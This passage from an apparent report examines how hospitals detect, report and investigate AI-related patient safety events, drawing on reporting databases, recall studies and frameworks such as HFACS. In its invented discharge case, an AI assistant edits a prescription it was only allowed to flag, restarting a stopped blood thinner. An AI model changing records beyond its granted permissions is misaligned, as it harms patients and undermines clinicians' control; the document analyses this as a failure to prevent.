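A search like the VA's could easily miss real events, as an invented example shows. Suppose that an AI tool contributed to one in 1,000 of a year's 180,000 reported events, or 180. If staff realised this in a fifth of those cases, and a tenth of those reporters wrote it down, about four reports would mention the tool's role. If half of those reports named only the product, such as Copilot, a search for "AI" would find about two reports in an average year, and none in about one year in six.

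The VA result is therefore good evidence that the department would not have known if the chat tools were unsafe, which makes it poor evidence that they were safe. That 35% of ECRI's respondents were unsure also suggests that organizations can be unaware of such errors, since most of these respondents are responsible for knowing about them.

None of the three findings is a rate of harm. Calculating a rate requires the number of patients harmed and the number exposed to the tool, and the VA had no way to measure how much its clinicians used the chat tools. ECRI's 9% represents about 11 respondents. It includes errors that changed a decision without hurting anybody, and it gives each respondent the same weight regardless of hospital size.

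A study in Kenya, which Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) summarise in *From model failure to system harm*, comes closer to a rate because its reviewers knew how many visits they had examined. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits (7.8%) to 16 primary-care clinics that used a language model, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final documentation. But the 7.8% figure measures bad advice rather than harm to patients, and a later trial with 9,691 patients found no serious adverse events that the researchers thought were related to the software.

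### What a useful report contains

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose twelve fields for a report of an AI-related incident. The table fills in these fields with invented entries for the version of the dosing case in which the pharmacist noticed the dose.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Dosing assistant, version 3.2 |
| Intended use | Suggest enoxaparin doses for new clots |
| Clinical setting | Medical ward, evening shift |
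| State of the inputs | Weight and kidney result both current and in the chart |
| Output and its uncertainty | 80 mg twice a day, with no warning |
| User's response | Doctor signed it; pharmacist had doubts but released the drug |
| Action that followed | Four injections over two days |
| Severity | Bleeding that needed a transfusion |
| Affected subgroup | Patients with severe kidney disease |
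| Corrective action | Hospital paused suggestions for this subgroup |
| Recurrence | Two similar suggestions earlier in the month |
| Exposure, where somebody can define it | 310 suggestions that month, 12 of them for this subgroup |

People reporting an event can easily leave out the software version, which is hard to recover later. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis of AI devices for radiology in which 44.9% had received software updates. If a report gives only the product's name, readers can't tell whether the vendor has already fixed the fault or has just introduced it.

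The last row makes the report much more informative. The three wrong suggestions were a quarter of the 12 made for patients with severe kidney disease, which would justify stopping the suggestions for those patients that day. As a share of all 310 suggestions, they were only about 1%, which might seem tolerable. A hospital can calculate the subgroup's rate only if it records the number of suggestions for that subgroup as well as the total.

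The intended-use entry in a report can reveal a role failure. If it read "draft notes", the reader would see that the doctor had asked the wrong tool for a dose. The hospital should enter the use it approved, not the vendor's description.

An authority failure would be much harder to find in these fields. The table records that the pharmacist had doubts and released the drug, but not that the pharmacist didn't know whether the pharmacy could hold the order. A hospital could add a question about whether anyone saw a problem and did not act on it, and another about whether that person knew who was entitled to act. It could also ask which written procedure applied and whether staff followed it.

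Nurses are unlikely to fill in all of this at the end of a shift, and requiring it would probably reduce the number of reports. The Patient Safety Authority asks reporters only to include "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the text, name the software or device, describe the context, and identify the contributing factors and the outcome. The nurse could name the software and describe what happened, the IT department could take the version, inputs and output from the logs, and the safety team could complete the rest.

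Several organisations are adding an AI category or tick box to their event reporting forms. The VA's patient safety centre plans to add a category in the next update of its reporting system and to run a campaign teaching staff to recognise and report AI-related events. At Duke Health, an AI flag on a report brings specialist reviewers into the investigation. Duke has also opened an inbox for problems that aren't safety events, which is a good idea because user irritation or repeated omissions may be early signs of a safety problem.

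MedStar's reporting system has an AI option too, but Ratwani told Healthcare Innovation that it is "a weak solution". The option depends on staff knowing that AI was involved, but they often don't know and may attribute the problem to something completely different.

Software could supply some of that knowledge by marking every order or note that an assistant helped to write. When the nurse opened a report about the enoxaparin, the form could show that the order began as an AI suggestion. The safety team could use the mark to find cases to review, but it would not establish that the AI caused the harm. In a hospital where an AI scribe drafts most of the notes, most harmed patients will have AI-written text in their records, whatever went wrong. MedStar is also preparing to test its AI tools regularly, which can reveal errors that nobody has reported.

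### A place to report outside the hospital

A single hospital may see a rare fault only once. ECRI has run a Problem Reporting Network for medical devices and technology since 1972, and in 2026 it added a way to report suspected AI errors, incorrect outputs and unsafe behaviour. Hospitals and individual clinicians can use it free and confidentially, and ECRI wants reports of near misses as well as errors that reached a patient.

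ECRI's clinical and engineering staff sort and investigate each report, then tell the person who sent it what they found. If they identify a safety risk in a technology, ECRI issues a hazard report with recommendations to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators. ECRI asks hospitals to keep using the state and federal reporting channels that apply to them.

The route covers software that regulators don't treat as a medical device, which is a big advantage for scribes and chat tools. In ECRI's survey, scribes were the AI tools respondents encountered most often (37%). Like other voluntary schemes, however, it will produce counts without denominators. If a scribe drops the word "null" from test results, a hazard report can warn every hospital that uses it. But staff at a hospital that never decided who may hold an order are less likely to see this as a technology problem and report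 it to ECRI, though other hospitals may well have the same gap.

### What the American device reports contain

The FDA collects reports about medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too. The database covers only medical devices, so it will rarely include errors by AI scribes or general chat tools. Most of the AI devices the FDA has authorised are for radiology.

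An early analysis, which Sebin and Karaman Sebin also cite, covered 266 reports about 25 devices between 2015 and October 2021. Its coders attributed the main problem to the device in 93% of reports and to how somebody used it in 7%. Patients were harmed in 10 of the 18 use problems (56%) and in 33 of the 248 device problems (13%), so use problems were about four times as likely to involve harm.

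The 93% figure is weak evidence against the claim that deployment causes a large share of AI failures. Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports, and they hear more about broken equipment than about confusion on a ward. A single mammography device accounted for 184 reports, most of them about mechanical or electrical trouble such as parts that moved unexpectedly. The coders attributed only 25 reports to errors by an algorithm, so the analysis also gives little support to the claim that the model is usually at fault.

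The fourfold difference in harm may also partly reflect which events get reported. A manufacturer must report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was hurt, but it may never hear about a harmless misuse. The use problems in the database could therefore be more harmful than use problems in general.

This coding scheme could identify some role failures because it had a category for using a device against its instructions. Seven reports fell into this category, and five of them described people who were having a heart attack while a home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm. The monitor is meant to detect irregular heartbeats, not heart attacks. Asking a note-drafting assistant for a dose is a similar mistake, because it also uses a tool for something it wasn't meant to do.

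The coders gave each report a single main problem, which hides any second cause. In one report, somebody planning radiotherapy at home on a small laptop accidentally moved the target area with a click. A colleague reviewed and approved the plan without noticing, and the patient received radiation in the wrong place. The coders classed this as user error. The failed review appears only in the text of the report, and nothing indicates whether the reviewer had been able to compare the plan with the original.

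A 2024 study by Handley and colleagues, cited by the Patient Safety Authority, found that many FDA reports contained too little information to show whether AI had contributed to the event.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched 823 AI devices with 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and about a third had no date. In 73%, the report did not record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. These details matter for role failures, which depend on who used the device and where.

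The FDA's reporting categories caused further problems. Each report has to describe a malfunction, an injury or a death, and there were 857 reports of malfunctions, 84 of injuries and 2 of deaths. In both death reports, the family gave no indication that the device was responsible. One manufacturer reported an injury after a patient had a false negative result from a heart analysis and later needed urgent treatment, but its investigation then traced the result to an analyst's mistake. Babic and colleagues found that many of the reported malfunctions were errors by technicians or analysts, which the database does not track.

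They also describe problems that nobody would report under any of these headings. If a model estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the model may still be working perfectly, and only a comparison across many patients would show otherwise. If a triage tool is useless, doctors may ignore it, and the manufacturer will never receive a complaint.

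A device can also have many reports without being dangerous. Two products, a laboratory system for identifying microbes and a home glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports, but their makers may be more conscientious about reporting. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* compares reports about a navigation system for sinus surgery before and after its maker added AI. In roughly three years without AI, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. A later increase would be worrying, but readers would need to know how many operations surgeons performed with each version to interpret it.

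### Adverse events and recalls

Other studies also count recalls, in which a company corrects a product or takes it off the market. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. They found 489 reported adverse events involving 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Companies had recalled 40 of the devices a total of 113 times, and 85 of those recalls (75%) were for software issues.

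Lin and colleagues sorted the recalls into software and hardware issues, physical harm to patients and other device malfunctions. None of these categories covers how people used the devices. One recall, of a system whose operator could bypass a safety lock after the smoke detector went off, is classed as a device failure. That fairly describes the design but leaves out whether operators were bypassing the lock, and why. Manufacturers had expected such problems, listing user errors as a risk for 30 devices and algorithm errors for 29 in the documents that supported clearance.

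The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes another 2025 study, which found that 60 of 950 devices accounted for 182 recall events. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or losses of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so a hospital that adopts a device soon after its launch should expect to do more of the checking itself.

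*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined the American reports on 903 devices with safety notices from 18 European countries, and classified the problems under a more detailed scheme of 27 international codes. One code, "usage", covers cases where people did not use a device as its manufacturer expected. Companies had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem (39%), compared with 31 of the 872 without one (4%).

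After adjusting for other features of the devices, Ren and colleagues estimated that a usage problem made a recall about 3.3 times as likely at any given time. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71, so the true effect could be very large or nothing. The code shows that somebody had reported a usage problem with the device, not that the company recalled it for that reason, so their conclusion that use-related problems most often triggered recalls goes further than their data. Software problems were almost as common, with 11 recalled devices.

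Half of the 18 devices with a report coded "insufficient information" had been recalled. Ren and colleagues suggest that vague reports may conceal serious malfunctions. This is plausible, but devices with many reports will also tend to have some vague ones.

The table shows whether each set of categories could reveal the failures that concern a hospital.

| Analysis | Categories | Could they show a role failure? | Could they show an authority failure? |
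|---|---|---|---|
| Early analysis of 266 reports | One main problem per report, including use against instructions | Sometimes | No |
| Babic and colleagues | Malfunction, injury or death | No | No |
| Lin and colleagues | The same three, plus software, hardware and physical reasons for recalls | No | No |
| Ren and colleagues | 27 codes for device problems, including usage | Partly | No |

The usage code can miss uses that a hospital has not approved, because it compares what people did with what the manufacturer expected, and the hospital may have approved much less. Suppose a manufacturer sells one assistant for both notes and doses, but the hospital has approved it only for notes. A doctor who asks it for a dose is still using it as the manufacturer expected.

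No study could have found an authority failure through these categories, so the absence of such failures from the results is not evidence that they are rare. The databases can't show that they are common either. A researcher could look for them in the reports' free text, but manufacturers wrote much of it and may know little about who was in charge on the ward.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report to the FDA every quarter any substantial change in a device's training data or conditions of use. In one of their examples, a developer tests a triage tool on general admissions, and a hospital then uses it to manage the queue for intensive care. The present system has no way to report such a change. Their proposal would reveal some role failures, provided that hospitals tell manufacturers how they use the tools. It would not reveal a case like that of the night doctor who believed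 only the day team could change a dose, because the device had worked and its manufacturer would have no reason to hear about it.

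## Investigating an event and classifying its cause

National databases record little about who was in charge on a ward, but a hospital's investigators can find out. They can interview the night doctor who left a dose unchanged and compare what an AI assistant did with the document that defined its role. Whether they recognise an authority failure depends on the evidence they save, the people they interview and the categories they use.

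In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old man takes the blood thinner apixaban because an irregular heartbeat puts him at risk of a stroke. He comes into hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer. On Tuesday the senior doctor treating the bleed stops the apixaban and writes in the notes that the patient should stay off it until a clinic visit in two weeks. On Friday evening the hospital's AI discharge assistant compares the drugs he took at home with those on the ward list, finds apixaban missing from the ward list, and adds it to his discharge prescription. A junior doctor signs the prescription. On Monday the man returns to hospital because he is bleeding again.

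### Saving the evidence

The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) is an American guide to investigating such events. The hospital first treats the patient, makes the situation safe for others and sets aside any equipment involved. Within 72 hours, it scores the event by how bad the harm was or could have been and how likely the event is to happen again. If the score is high enough, a team of four to six people investigates, usually for no more than 30 to 45 days. The team interviews people involved in the event but doesn't include them, because they may steer the investigation away from their own part or insist on excessive remedies. For the same reason, the team should probably interview the assistant's clinical and technology owners rather than include them.

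A vendor may update an assistant the same night an event occurs, so investigators need a record of the software as it was on Friday. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what to keep. For the discharge assistant, this would include the developer's standing instructions, the drug lists and notes it read, its output, its exact version and settings, and the systems it could read or change. Investigators also need a log of changes, because the cause may be an update from months before. The hospital should add a copy of the screen as the doctor saw it.

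Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A line such as "apixaban omitted in error" would be a useful lead, but it would not prove how the model reached its answer.

The vendor may hold much of this evidence, and only for a short time. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing. A hospital has good privacy reasons to want such an agreement. But if the hospital keeps no copy, a 45-day investigation could outlast the logs, and an error discovered after six months would be very hard to reconstruct.

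Investigators may not think to save logs if the assistant contributed to the event by staying silent. If it had compared two lists and missed a real difference, the case would look like an ordinary human oversight. For every event in which somebody missed something, *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI decision support, recommends checking whether an AI system was active at the time.

### Reconstructing the steps and comparing them with the rules

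The team next draws up a timeline of the event and compares it with what should have happened under the clinical protocol and the AI assistant's written role definition.

| When | What happened | What the rules in force required |
|---|---|---|
| June | An update let the assistant edit prescriptions | The assistant's owner reviews every update, but the owner had left in May |
| Tuesday | The senior doctor stopped apixaban and recorded why | The same |
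| Friday, 17:10 | The assistant added apixaban to the prescription | It may flag a difference between lists but not change a prescription |
| Friday, 17:40 | The junior doctor signed for eleven drugs | Only the senior doctor treating a bleed may restart a blood thinner |
| Friday, 18:15 | The man left with his tablets | A pharmacist first checks the prescription against the notes, but none was on duty after 17:00 |

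The timeline has four deviations, and the team has to find out why each one occurred. Following the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, the guide has interviewers ask why people's actions "made sense" to them at the time. The junior doctor might give a reason that no log would have revealed: the screen marked the list "reconciled", which on this ward had always meant that a pharmacist had checked it.

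The guide also includes 75 prompts for areas the team might overlook. Several could uncover a governance failure, including prompts about whether anyone had assigned responsibility for risk and what got in the way if staff didn't use a written policy. None covers whether staff knew who was entitled to make the decision, so a hospital would have to add a prompt for that.

The team should choose a category only after it has extracted the evidence, reconstructed the event and attributed the errors. *G-SHARE* (Xiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-step guideline from the Chinese nuclear industry that follows this order. It notes that analysts may reach different conclusions even with a guideline. Classifying too early would probably make this worse, because a team that has already settled on "medication error" has little reason to ask who owned the assistant.

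### The AI Morbidity and Mortality framework

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* adapts the meetings in which surgeons review cases to AI. After somebody detects an error or near miss, a clinician fills in a standard form, the hospital preserves the evidence, a group from several disciplines reviews the case, and the hospital tracks the corrective action. If a clinician used a consumer tool that the hospital never approved, the reviewers treat the lack of testing, logging and accountability as part of the event.

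The clinician's form has twelve fields: a title, how the event came to light, the setting, the tool, the user's role, the clinical context, the input, the output, the output that would have been safe, what was wrong, the actual or possible harm, and literature to support that judgement.

The form has no separate field for what the clinician did with the output. This may be an oversight, because the framework's minimum list includes the action taken. But the gap is serious for authority failures, where the important fact may be that a doctor read a correct recommendation and did nothing.

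Investigators then add ten fields, filled in here for the discharge case.

| Investigator's field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool owner | Nobody since May |
| Approved use | Compare drug lists and flag differences |
| Actual use | Edited a prescription |
| Deployment status | Approved, but not with permission to edit |
| Version and configuration | Version 4.1, with editing switched on in June |
| Source data | Complete, including the reason for stopping apixaban |
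| Auditability | Inputs, outputs and clicks all logged |
| Monitoring and detection | The pharmacist's check should have caught the error, but nobody was on duty |
| Corrective-action pathway | The hospital can switch off editing, but the vendor has to fix the comparison |
| Governance vulnerability | No one reviewed the June update |

These fields are much better than the clinician's form at finding governance and role failures. A role failure shows up as a mismatch between approved and actual use. The fields still don't cover who was entitled to restart the apixaban, which concerns the doctors rather than the tool.

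To attribute the event, reviewers trace the risk through each step: the patient's situation, the input, the output, its display, the user's interpretation, the action, the consequence, the detection and the institution's response. They mark where the risk entered and where it passed through, so they don't have to choose between blaming the software and blaming the clinician. In the discharge case, risk entered in June with the unreviewed update and again on Friday, when the assistant treated a deliberate stop as an omission. It then passed through a misleading label, a signature and an empty pharmacy.

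Finally, reviewers classify the event on four axes. The trigger is the condition that exposed the weakness, and the mechanism is how the AI or the workflow around it produced the risk. The clinical pathway is the effect on care, and the corrective action is the remedy. In one of the framework's examples, a bystander plays down a patient's symptoms (trigger), the model gives the bystander's comments too much weight (mechanism), and the patient gets too low a priority (clinical pathway). The hospital then tests the model on similar comments and adds safeguards for escalation (corrective action).

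In the discharge case, a reviewer could accurately describe the mechanism as "mistook a deliberate stop for an omission" or "changed a prescription without authority". A reviewer who recorded only the misreading would probably ask the vendor for a better model and leave the editing permission in place.

### A test with 20 agreements out of 20

To demonstrate the framework, two clinicians independently classified five cases on all four axes and agreed on all 20 classifications. The cases were short vignettes with outputs from Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one, a new patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks for methotrexate every day, as printed on her bottle. Patients with this disease take it weekly, and daily doses can kill, but the model recommended the refill. In the others, the model:

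- chose an antibiotic that interacts dangerously with warfarin;
- gave no weight-based dose of amoxicillin for a 17 kg child;
- renewed a contraceptive pill containing oestrogen for a woman who had had an unexplained clot;
- overlooked the extra steroids that a long-term prednisone patient needed for surgery.

Both raters were authors. The initials in the results, SB and PM, match Sanjay Basu and Paulius Mui, who also worked on the method. Two people who developed a classification together are likely to apply it the same way, but a hospital's reviewers would not have helped develop it.

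The test was also very small. If all 20 classifications were independent, 20 agreements would be consistent with a true agreement rate as low as 86% (0.05^(1/20)). But the four classifications of each case are closely related. If each case is counted once, five agreements out of five are consistent with a rate as low as 55% (0.05^(1/5)).

The choice of cases matters even more, because in all five the listed mechanism is an error in the model's output, such as a missed interaction or an uncalculated dose. Nobody in the vignettes acts on the advice, lacks the authority to act or skips a required check. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about whether reviewers could recognise an authority failure or agree on one. That would probably be harder, because authority failures leave so little record. This limits what the result can support, but it is not a reason to reject the method,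 because the framework is presented as a proposal that still needs testing across institutions.

### The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) focuses far more on the organisation. It came out of work on military aviation accidents and turns the slices in James Reason's Swiss cheese model into named categories. *An analysis of systemic incident investigation methodologies* describes its four levels: unsafe acts by workers, preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. Unsafe supervision includes inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations, failure to correct a known problem, and violations by supervisors. Organisational influences include resources, culture and processes.

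Analysts start with the unsafe act and work upwards. In the discharge case, the unsafe act is the junior doctor's signature. The "reconciled" label and poor coordination between the ward and the pharmacy are preconditions. Managers scheduled evening discharges without a pharmacist, which counts as planning an inappropriate operation. The unfilled post of owner falls under organisational processes.

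*Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* (Jabin, 2026) applied HFACS and four other schemes to a single event in a heart intensive care unit. On 18 January 2026 the central monitoring system lost its server connection at about 11:00 and again at about 13:00. Staff discovered this only at 16:00, when they looked for the recordings. A trained user followed the restart instructions, the system froze, and the IT department had to restart it. Jabin found no confirmed harm to patients.

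The World Health Organization's classification put the event under documentation and information. HFACS put it under technology, supervision and organisation rather than unsafe acts by staff, because nobody had arranged an alert for a lost connection and the system had no backup. A manager who read only the first classification might look for a records problem, while one who read the second would ask who was responsible for monitoring the system.

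Jabin concludes that the cause under all five schemes is the system, not front-line error. That seems right, but the schemes' agreement is weak evidence because they were all applied to the same short report, which already identified the infrastructure as the cause.

The event also shows a problem with applying HFACS to AI. HFACS defines unsafe acts as things people do, so faulty software is classified as part of their surroundings. That works for a lost server connection, but not for an assistant that edits a prescription by itself. The edit is the most important act in the case, yet it would count only as a precondition for a doctor's mistake.

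HFACS has at least had a harder reliability test. In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues had three trained analysts independently classify observations from heart operations. Agreement was 0.635 in one study and 0.642 in another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the system's developers took part in this research too, and the material was quite different from the five AI vignettes. Still, about 0.64 is a more realistic expectation than perfect agreement when trained people sort messy events into fixed categories.

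### Where other schemes put these failures

Schemes for AI incidents outside medicine are at an early stage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent". In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) classify public reports by the system's goal, its technology and the likely technical cause. They were largely limited to this information because outsiders seldom know what happened inside the organisation.

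Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups: system factors, such as training and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the task and the available tools; and cognitive errors, which are faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. One contextual factor is access to more tools than the task requires, which closely fits the discharge assistant's editing permission.

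Some classification schemes cover governance directly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) separates failures in how AI agents interact from failures in governance practices, but excludes cases in which a person breaks the agreed rules. *AI Governance Failures in Healthcare* (Gupta, 2026) links four characteristics of governance to the structure, process and outcome of care. Gupta applies this grid to two algorithms that affected large groups of American patients, so the grid is better suited to policy than to a single event on a ward.

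*Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* assigns each kind of output to a tier with its own checks, and names who is responsible and who is accountable. In its worked example, a junior clinician accepts an AI drug-interaction alert without the verification the rules required, and the patient's medication is wrongly changed. The framework classifies the missing verification as a governance failure, not just an individual error.

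None of these schemes has a category called role failure or authority failure, so the placements below are approximate.

| Scheme | Role failure | Authority failure | Departure from protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Morbidity and Mortality* | Mismatch between approved and actual use | No field of its own; perhaps "governance vulnerability" | Mechanism, in the reviewers' own words |
| HFACS | Supervision, as a planned inappropriate operation | Divided between poor coordination and organisational processes | Unsafe act, or a supervisor's violation |
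| Ezell and colleagues | Context, under the definition of the task | Excessive tool access if software acted; no place if a person did | Cognitive error if software departed; no place if a person did |
| Pittaras and McGregor | No place | No place | No place |
| Reid and colleagues | Governance practices | Governance practices | Excluded if a person broke the rules |
| *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* | Output used without the checks for its tier | Breach of the named responsibilities | Governance failure if a required check is missing |

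A hospital could combine the investigator's fields from the AI framework with the upper levels of HFACS and add a question about who was entitled to decide. But even a complete list of failures wouldn't establish which ones caused the harm.

### Two questions about cause

Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out that a model's error may harm nobody, while a correct output can still lead to harm if the people who must verify it lack time or authority. Investigators can separate the two with a pair of counterfactual questions, meaning questions about what would have happened if one thing had been different:

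- **Output:** Would a correct output have prevented the harm?
- **Rules:** Would the same output have done harm if roles and authority had been as written?

The table gives the four possible pairs of answers, each with a version of the discharge case.

| Would correct output have prevented the harm? | Would the same output have done harm with roles and authority as written? | Cause | Version of the case |
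|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The output | The senior doctor and the pharmacist both do their jobs, but the assistant has wrongly reported that the ulcer has healed |
| No | No | Roles or authority | The assistant correctly lists apixaban as stopped, and a doctor from another team restarts it without asking |
| Yes | No | Both together | The original case |
| No | Yes | Neither | The senior doctor restarts apixaban after the clinic visit, as planned, and a new ulcer bleeds |

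In the original case, a correct comparison would have left apixaban off the prescription, and nothing suggests that the junior doctor would have added it. Under the written roles and authority, the assistant's mistake would have reached the junior doctor only as a flag, the junior doctor would have had to ask the senior doctor, and a pharmacist would have checked the result. Either way, the man would probably not have bled, so the harm had joint causes. The assistant got an approved task wrong, which is a capability failure. It also changed a prescription it wasn't entitled to change, which is an authority failure. Nobody had reviewed the update that made this possible, which is a governance failure.

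A "yes" to the output question doesn't by itself make an event a capability failure, because the hospital may never have approved the assistant for the task. Investigators use the question to identify a cause and the role definition to classify it.

The rules question restores every rule at once, so investigators should also restore them one at a time. Here, removing the editing permission, asking the senior doctor or having a pharmacist on duty might each have been enough to prevent the event, so it would be arbitrary to call any one of them the root cause. The National Patient Safety Foundation dislikes the term "root cause analysis" partly because it implies that there is only one cause.

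The answers are estimates, and a hospital can sometimes test them. It could mix the same prescription and notes in with ordinary ones and give them to ten pharmacists who don't know the case. If eight noticed the apixaban, the missing check would probably have prevented the harm, although with only ten pharmacists the true detection rate could be from 44% to 97%. The hospital could also rerun the assistant many times on the same records to see how often it repeats the mistake.

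Asking whether a correct output would have prevented the event can mislead investigators when two causes were each sufficient. For example, a junior doctor might have decided to restart apixaban before opening the assistant's incorrect draft. A correct draft might then have changed nothing, so the assistant would appear not to have contributed. The team should still record the error, because a similar one could mislead a doctor who had not already decided.

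### Hindsight, the last signature and missing logs

Once investigators know that the man bled, the note saying he should stay off apixaban looks impossible to miss. On Friday it was one line in four days of notes, and the doctor had eleven drugs to sign for. Investigators can help correct for this hindsight bias by reconstructing the doctor's screen and workload as they were at 17:40, and by showing the case to a few colleagues without telling them the outcome.

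The counterfactual questions are prone to hindsight bias, because somebody who knows the outcome can always think of a way to avoid it. Relias Media's *Five rules to follow with root-cause analysis* says the purpose of an investigation is to explain why the event occurred in the system as it stood, not to find ways it could have been avoided. The rules question is safer than searching for anything that might have helped, because it considers only rules the hospital had already written down.

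Investigators also tend to attribute an event to the last person who handled the case. The junior doctor can be identified from a named, timed signature, but the June update has no owner to interview. HFACS may reinforce this tendency if a team starts with the unsafe act and runs out of time before examining the upper levels. The NHS representative who attributed a false diabetes diagnosis to "human error" also stopped at about the level of the unsafe act.

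Two of the National Patient Safety Foundation's five rules for writing causal statements help prevent investigations from simply blaming a clinician. They require an investigation to identify the preceding cause of any human error or violation of procedure, so "the doctor signed without checking" can't be the final finding. The foundation's guide also bars hospitals from using the team's findings to discipline staff, and leaves blameworthy acts to a separate process. Blaming the software can be just as convenient as blaming a clinician, because no one in the room has to defend it.

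Missing logs make either mistake easier. If nobody saved the output, the team can't know whether the assistant or the doctor added the apixaban. Rerunning the assistant won't resolve this if the vendor has since changed it. Under *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, reviewers can proceed without the logs, but they record the gap as a limitation and, where relevant, treat it as a governance vulnerability.

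It is sensible to record missing logs as a governance problem, as long as the team keeps that finding separate from the cause of the harm. The missing logs didn't cause the man's bleeding. If the evidence can't show whether the model's output was wrong, the team should record the answer as unknown. Otherwise, hospitals with the worst records would appear to have the fewest model errors and the most governance failures.

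### The objection that governance explains everything

Critics can reasonably object that "governance failure" fits any event in hindsight, so the label doesn't distinguish one event from another. If the assistant made a mistake, a reviewer can say the hospital should have tested it. If the hospital did test it, the reviewer can say it should have tested more or bought something else.

The usual methods of investigation strengthen this objection. They require a preceding cause for every human error, so a team that follows the rules will nearly always end up with a finding about the organisation. A large number of such findings is therefore poor evidence that organisations cause most events. Some HFACS categories are also very broad. An older military version, the Department of Defense's *DoD HFACS7.0*, includes the question of whether supervision was "inadequate", and it is hard to answer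 no after an accident. In the heart unit, Jabin listed the separation between clinical and IT staff as an organisational influence, but many hospitals have the same separation when nothing goes wrong.

The best reply is to require a governance finding to name the missing or broken rule. This extends another of the Foundation's five rules, which counts a failure to act as a cause only if somebody already had a duty to act. The finding should also show that the rule was in force before the event, name the role that had to follow it, and explain how following it would have prevented the harm.

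"Oversight of the assistant was inadequate" fails this test, and the Foundation's guide also advises teams to avoid the word "inadequate". This finding would pass: "Hospital policy required the assistant's owner to review each update. The post was vacant in June, so nobody noticed that the update let the assistant edit prescriptions, which increased the likelihood that it would restart a stopped drug."

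A missing rule is harder to prove than a broken one because the hospital has no document to compare with the event. Investigators have to show that another source required the hospital to write the rule. The Department of Health in the Australian state of Victoria accepts standards and guidelines for practice, or other duties to provide care, as sources. For an AI assistant, the source might also be a law, the manufacturer's instructions or the hospital's own policy on approving software.

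The guide's example rejects the statement that a nurse failed to check for urgent orders every half hour, and replaces it with the statement that nurses were not assigned to check at specified times. This is fairer to the nurse, but it doesn't identify who had a duty to assign these checks. The finding should name that duty too, because managers deserve the same protection from hindsight as nurses.

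The same test classifies the unverified alert differently than *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* does. The rule existed and a clinician didn't follow it, so the event was a departure from protocol. It was also a governance failure if, for example, the hospital had promised time or staff for the verification and provided neither, but without a finding of that kind, calling it a governance failure adds nothing.

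This standard will probably undercount governance failures, but that is worth accepting for a count that a sceptic could check. When a hospital has few written rules, investigators are less likely to find one that would have stopped the output, so the harm will tend to look like the model's fault alone. External standards for AI assistants are new and incomplete, so they fill only part of the gap. Investigators will sometimes find a dangerous arrangement that nobody had a clear duty to prevent. They should record it as a hazard and recommend a rule, but not count it as a proven cause.

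### Assigning the action

Each finding then needs an action, a deadline and a person responsible for it. The National Patient Safety Foundation recommends giving the work to an individual with the authority to carry it out, rather than to a committee. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* adds that the body reviewing the case should be independent of the AI's developers and vendors, and should have explicit authority to assign work to clinical and informatics staff and to pursue it with vendors. A review group without that authority could identify the editing permission as a cause but be unable to get it removed.

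In the discharge case, the head of IT could switch off editing, the chief pharmacist could arrange evening cover, and the medical director could appoint a new owner for the assistant. The vendor is responsible for fixing the faulty comparison, but the hospital may not be able to order it to do so. The new owner would therefore have to press the vendor for a fix and keep the assistant restricted until it arrives.

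## Choosing corrective measures and checking that they work

Several causes led the discharge assistant to restart a blood thinner, and no single remedy would address them all. A better model, for example, could still edit prescriptions it was not authorized to change.

| Cause | A change that addresses it | A change that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets an approved task wrong | Correct the model or its data, or withdraw the task | Reminding doctors that they answer for what they sign |
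| Nobody defined the assistant's role | Define and test the permitted uses, and block the others | A more accurate model |
| The assistant has no owner | Appoint one who has the power to restrict it | Retraining the doctor who signed |
| The check doesn't catch errors | Give the checker time, the source material and the authority to reject | Adding a second person who reads the same AI summary |
| Staff depart from protocol without good reason | Remove whatever makes the shortcut attractive | Reissuing the protocol |

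For the nurse who took enoxaparin from the ward cabinet, removing the attraction might mean faster pharmacy cover in the afternoon.

### How the action hierarchy ranks remedies

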